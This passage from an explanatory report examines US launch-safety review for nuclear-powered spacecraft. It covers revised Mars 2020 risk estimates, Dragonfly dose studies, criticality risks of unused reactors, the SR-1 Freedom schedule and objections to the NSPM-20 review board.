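| Chance of an accident | 1 in 41 | 1 in 80 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a release | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 960 | 2.7 |
| Average release (curies) | 16 | 980 | 63 |
| Expected cancer deaths per million missions | 29 | 490 | 17 |

In 2014 the analysts described their risk estimates as uncertain by a factor of 25. Three of the six risk measures Clayton compares later rose by more than that, including land contamination, which rose by a factor of 98. The main reason was new modelling of propellant fires, impacts and the escape of plutonium. Better models had also moved Cassini's risk estimates outside their earlier uncertainty range between 1995 and 1997.

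This also casts doubt on the 2019 intervals. Clayton says most of the uncertainty in the mission's risk comes from uncertainty about accident probabilities. But between the two studies the overall accident probability only halved, while the average release rose 63-fold. The interval for doses above 25 rem spans a factor of 14, so it probably leaves out much of the model uncertainty.

### Dragonfly's early dose estimates

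Dragonfly, a rotorcraft that will explore Saturn's moon Titan, is due to launch in 2028, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Dragonfly Mission Confirmed for 2028 Launch to Saturn’s Moon Titan*. It will carry the same type of generator as Perseverance and up to 43 heater units, containing 60,400 curies in total. That amount places the launch in at least Tier II, but only a full safety analysis can show whether it belongs in Tier III.

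*Radiological Consequence Evaluation for Dragonfly Mission*, an early study by McHugh and Wheeler (2021), calculates doses for assumed fires and explosions but does not estimate their probabilities, so it does not settle the question. In the worst case, a 10-megawatt fire in calm, stable air turns 0.35% of the 60,400 curies of plutonium, or 211 curies, into breathable particles, and the most exposed person receives 21.4 rem. The highest dose from a 1,000-megawatt fire is only 0.06 rem because the fire's heat carries the plume much higher.

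The evidence is weak for McHugh and Wheeler's conclusion that their doses can be considered bounding for Mars 2020. In the Mars 2020 analysis, the average release from an accident soon after lift-off was 1,130 curies, more than five times their figure. In their own worst case, a release of about 250 curies would give a dose above 25 rem. Their 0.35% comes from a handbook value for molten plutonium metal, but the generator contains ceramic fuel inside iridium and graphite. They do warn that the releases in the two studies are not comparable because the methods differ so much.

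The Mars 2020 results also include higher doses, with a 99th percentile of 55 rem for accidents in which the spacecraft fell back before reaching orbit and plutonium escaped. The chance of a dose that high from such an accident was below 1 in 10 million, so it may not matter for the decision. Without probabilities, the Dragonfly study cannot show whether a high dose is that unlikely.

Helton and colleagues report that in 2023 Dragonfly was at the first stage of the board's process, in which members follow a mission's safety work and give general feedback.

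### Why an unused reactor is different

A reactor that has never run contains very little radioactivity. A few hundred kilograms of fresh uranium fuel would hold only a few curies, compared with the 59,000 in Perseverance's generator. If a rocket exploded and scattered this fuel, the radiation doses would be small.

The main danger at launch is that an accident starts a chain reaction. An impact could crush the core or shift its control mechanisms. Water could flood the core and slow the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium nuclei. Engineers describe how close a reactor is to a chain reaction with the multiplication factor k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. The reaction sustains itself when k is 1 and dies out when k is lower.

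Because of this threshold, a small modelling error can have a large effect. Suppose a model gives k = 0.97 for a flooded core, with a normally distributed error. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the chance that k is really 1 or more is 0.13%. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the chance is 6.7%, about 50 times as high.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance of a launch accident, half of such accidents flood the core, and 5% of accidental chain reactions give someone more than 25 rem. The probability of such a dose is then 0.7 in a million with the smaller error, which is below the Tier III threshold, and 33 in a million with the larger error, which is more than three times the guideline. This example shows why designers want a wide margin below k = 1.

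According to NASA's handbook, designers should consider core flooding and impacts on land and water. They could lock the controls in the shutdown position for launch, inject a material that absorbs neutrons, or use a flight safety system that breaks the reactor apart. The last option is another difference from a plutonium generator, whose fuel containers are meant to stay intact.

Re-entry is more dangerous once a reactor has run, because fission has produced new radioactive elements. A reactor that generates 100 kilowatts of heat for 100 days would produce about 30 curies each of caesium-137 and strontium-90, which have half-lives of around 30 years, along with many shorter-lived products. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954, whose reactor had operated, re-entered and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada.

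### SR-1 Freedom

NASA plans to launch Space Reactor-1 Freedom, or SR-1, towards Mars in December 2028, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NASA and Radiant selected to receive HALEU*. The reactor will power electric thrusters, and the spacecraft will deliver three small helicopters to Mars.

NASA (2026) announced on 24 November that it had settled key elements of the spacecraft after a major review. Under the flight plan in Jspace News' *SR-1 Freedom review settles a shorter reactor boom* (2026), the reactor will start only after the spacecraft has left Earth orbit. It will run for a while, shut down during the cruise to Mars and restart after the helicopters are released.

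This plan removes the risk that a used reactor falls from Earth orbit soon after launch. Two other re-entry risks remain. The spacecraft could get stuck in orbit and fall back with its unused fuel, or controllers could lose it after the first run and it could hit Earth years later. The estimated probability of such long-term accidents can change a lot. For Mars 2020, the estimate for the long-term re-entry phase rose from 1 in a million in 2014 to 143 in a million in 2019.

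Judging by its fuel, SR-1 would be a Tier II mission. The Department of Energy has conditionally committed high-assay low-enriched uranium, which contains between 5% and 20% uranium-235, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations*. NSPM-20 puts reactors with less than 20% in Tier II, where NASA's administrator could authorise the launch after the board's review. But a 1 in a million chance of a dose above 25 rem would move the mission to Tier III, whatever its fuel. Public reports on the October design review gave neither a tier nor the status of the safety review.

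The schedule is tight. If the board follows its usual timing, it will issue its evaluation between December 2027 and June 2028. As of November 2026, NASA had not decided the reactor's power output or running time. The running time matters little for a launch accident, but it determines how much radioactive material the spacecraft would carry if it later returned to Earth.

### What changed in 2026

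Two White House directives in 2026 affected space launches, but neither rewrote the tiers or the dose guidelines.

In an April memorandum, the White House (2026) told NASA to develop a reactor that could be ready for launch to the Moon by 2030 and told the military to pursue one in space by 2031. It also asked agencies to look for ways to make safety analysis and launch approval more efficient, such as reusing the analysis of one reactor for several missions or accepting each other's analyses. NSPM-20 already allowed a mission to reuse a reactor's safety report if the mission stayed within the conditions the report covered. Wider sharing would save work and let reviewers study one design in more depth, but a mistake in a shared analysis would affect every mission that relied on it.

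*The National Space Transportation Policy* (White House, August 2026) does not mention nuclear systems. It revokes the 2013 transportation policy and overrides earlier presidential memoranda only where they conflict with it. The Office of Space Commerce's *U.S. Space Policies* still lists the 2019 nuclear memorandum, NSPM-20, alongside the new policy. The launch process for SR-1 therefore remains the one in NSPM-20.

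### Objections to the new process

The strongest objection is that nobody outside the mission now has to make a second estimate of the risk. For Cassini, the panel's own calculations gave decision-makers a check on DOE's numbers. A board that only reads an analysis can question its assumptions, but it may not discover how much the answer would change under different ones. The large revisions to the Mars 2020 estimates suggest that this would be useful to know. Helton and colleagues reply that early feedback and a standing membership should make reviews more efficient and consistent, and the board can still ask the mission for more analysis. This reply is reasonable for a generator that has flown before but less convincing for a new reactor.

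NASA also sponsors the safety analysis for its own missions, appoints a member of the board and, in Tiers I and II, authorises the launch. NSPM-20 requires the NASA administrator and the head of the sponsoring agency to agree on the terms of each review, and for a NASA mission these are the same person. As safeguards, the board has no permanent chair, treats NASA as one equal member and expects agencies to appoint people without a conflict of interest. But its playbook is not binding and, according to NASA's handbook, specialists have no agreed definition of a "gap", which is what the board has to find.

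Starting late can also weaken a review. By the time of the 2019 analysis for Mars 2020, NASA had already chosen the rocket and fuelled the power system, which Clayton describes as part of an "irrevocable commitment" of money and resources. NSPM-20 addresses this by directing the board to become involved soon after the conceptual design, when changes are still affordable. SR-1 will test whether early involvement works on a short schedule.

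Critics concerned about nuclear weapons have focused on the fuel. US officials claimed as recently as 2018 that space reactors needed weapons-grade uranium to keep their weight down. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas obtained a government study through a freedom of information request that found a planned Moon reactor did not need it, according to SpaceRef's *U.S. Government Finds that Reactor for Moon Does Not Require Bomb-Grade Uranium*. NASA's choice of low-enriched uranium for SR-1 largely meets the critics' objection. It also means that the fuel alone does not require the White House to decide on the launch, although enrichment is a poor guide to how likely an accident is or how much harm it would do.
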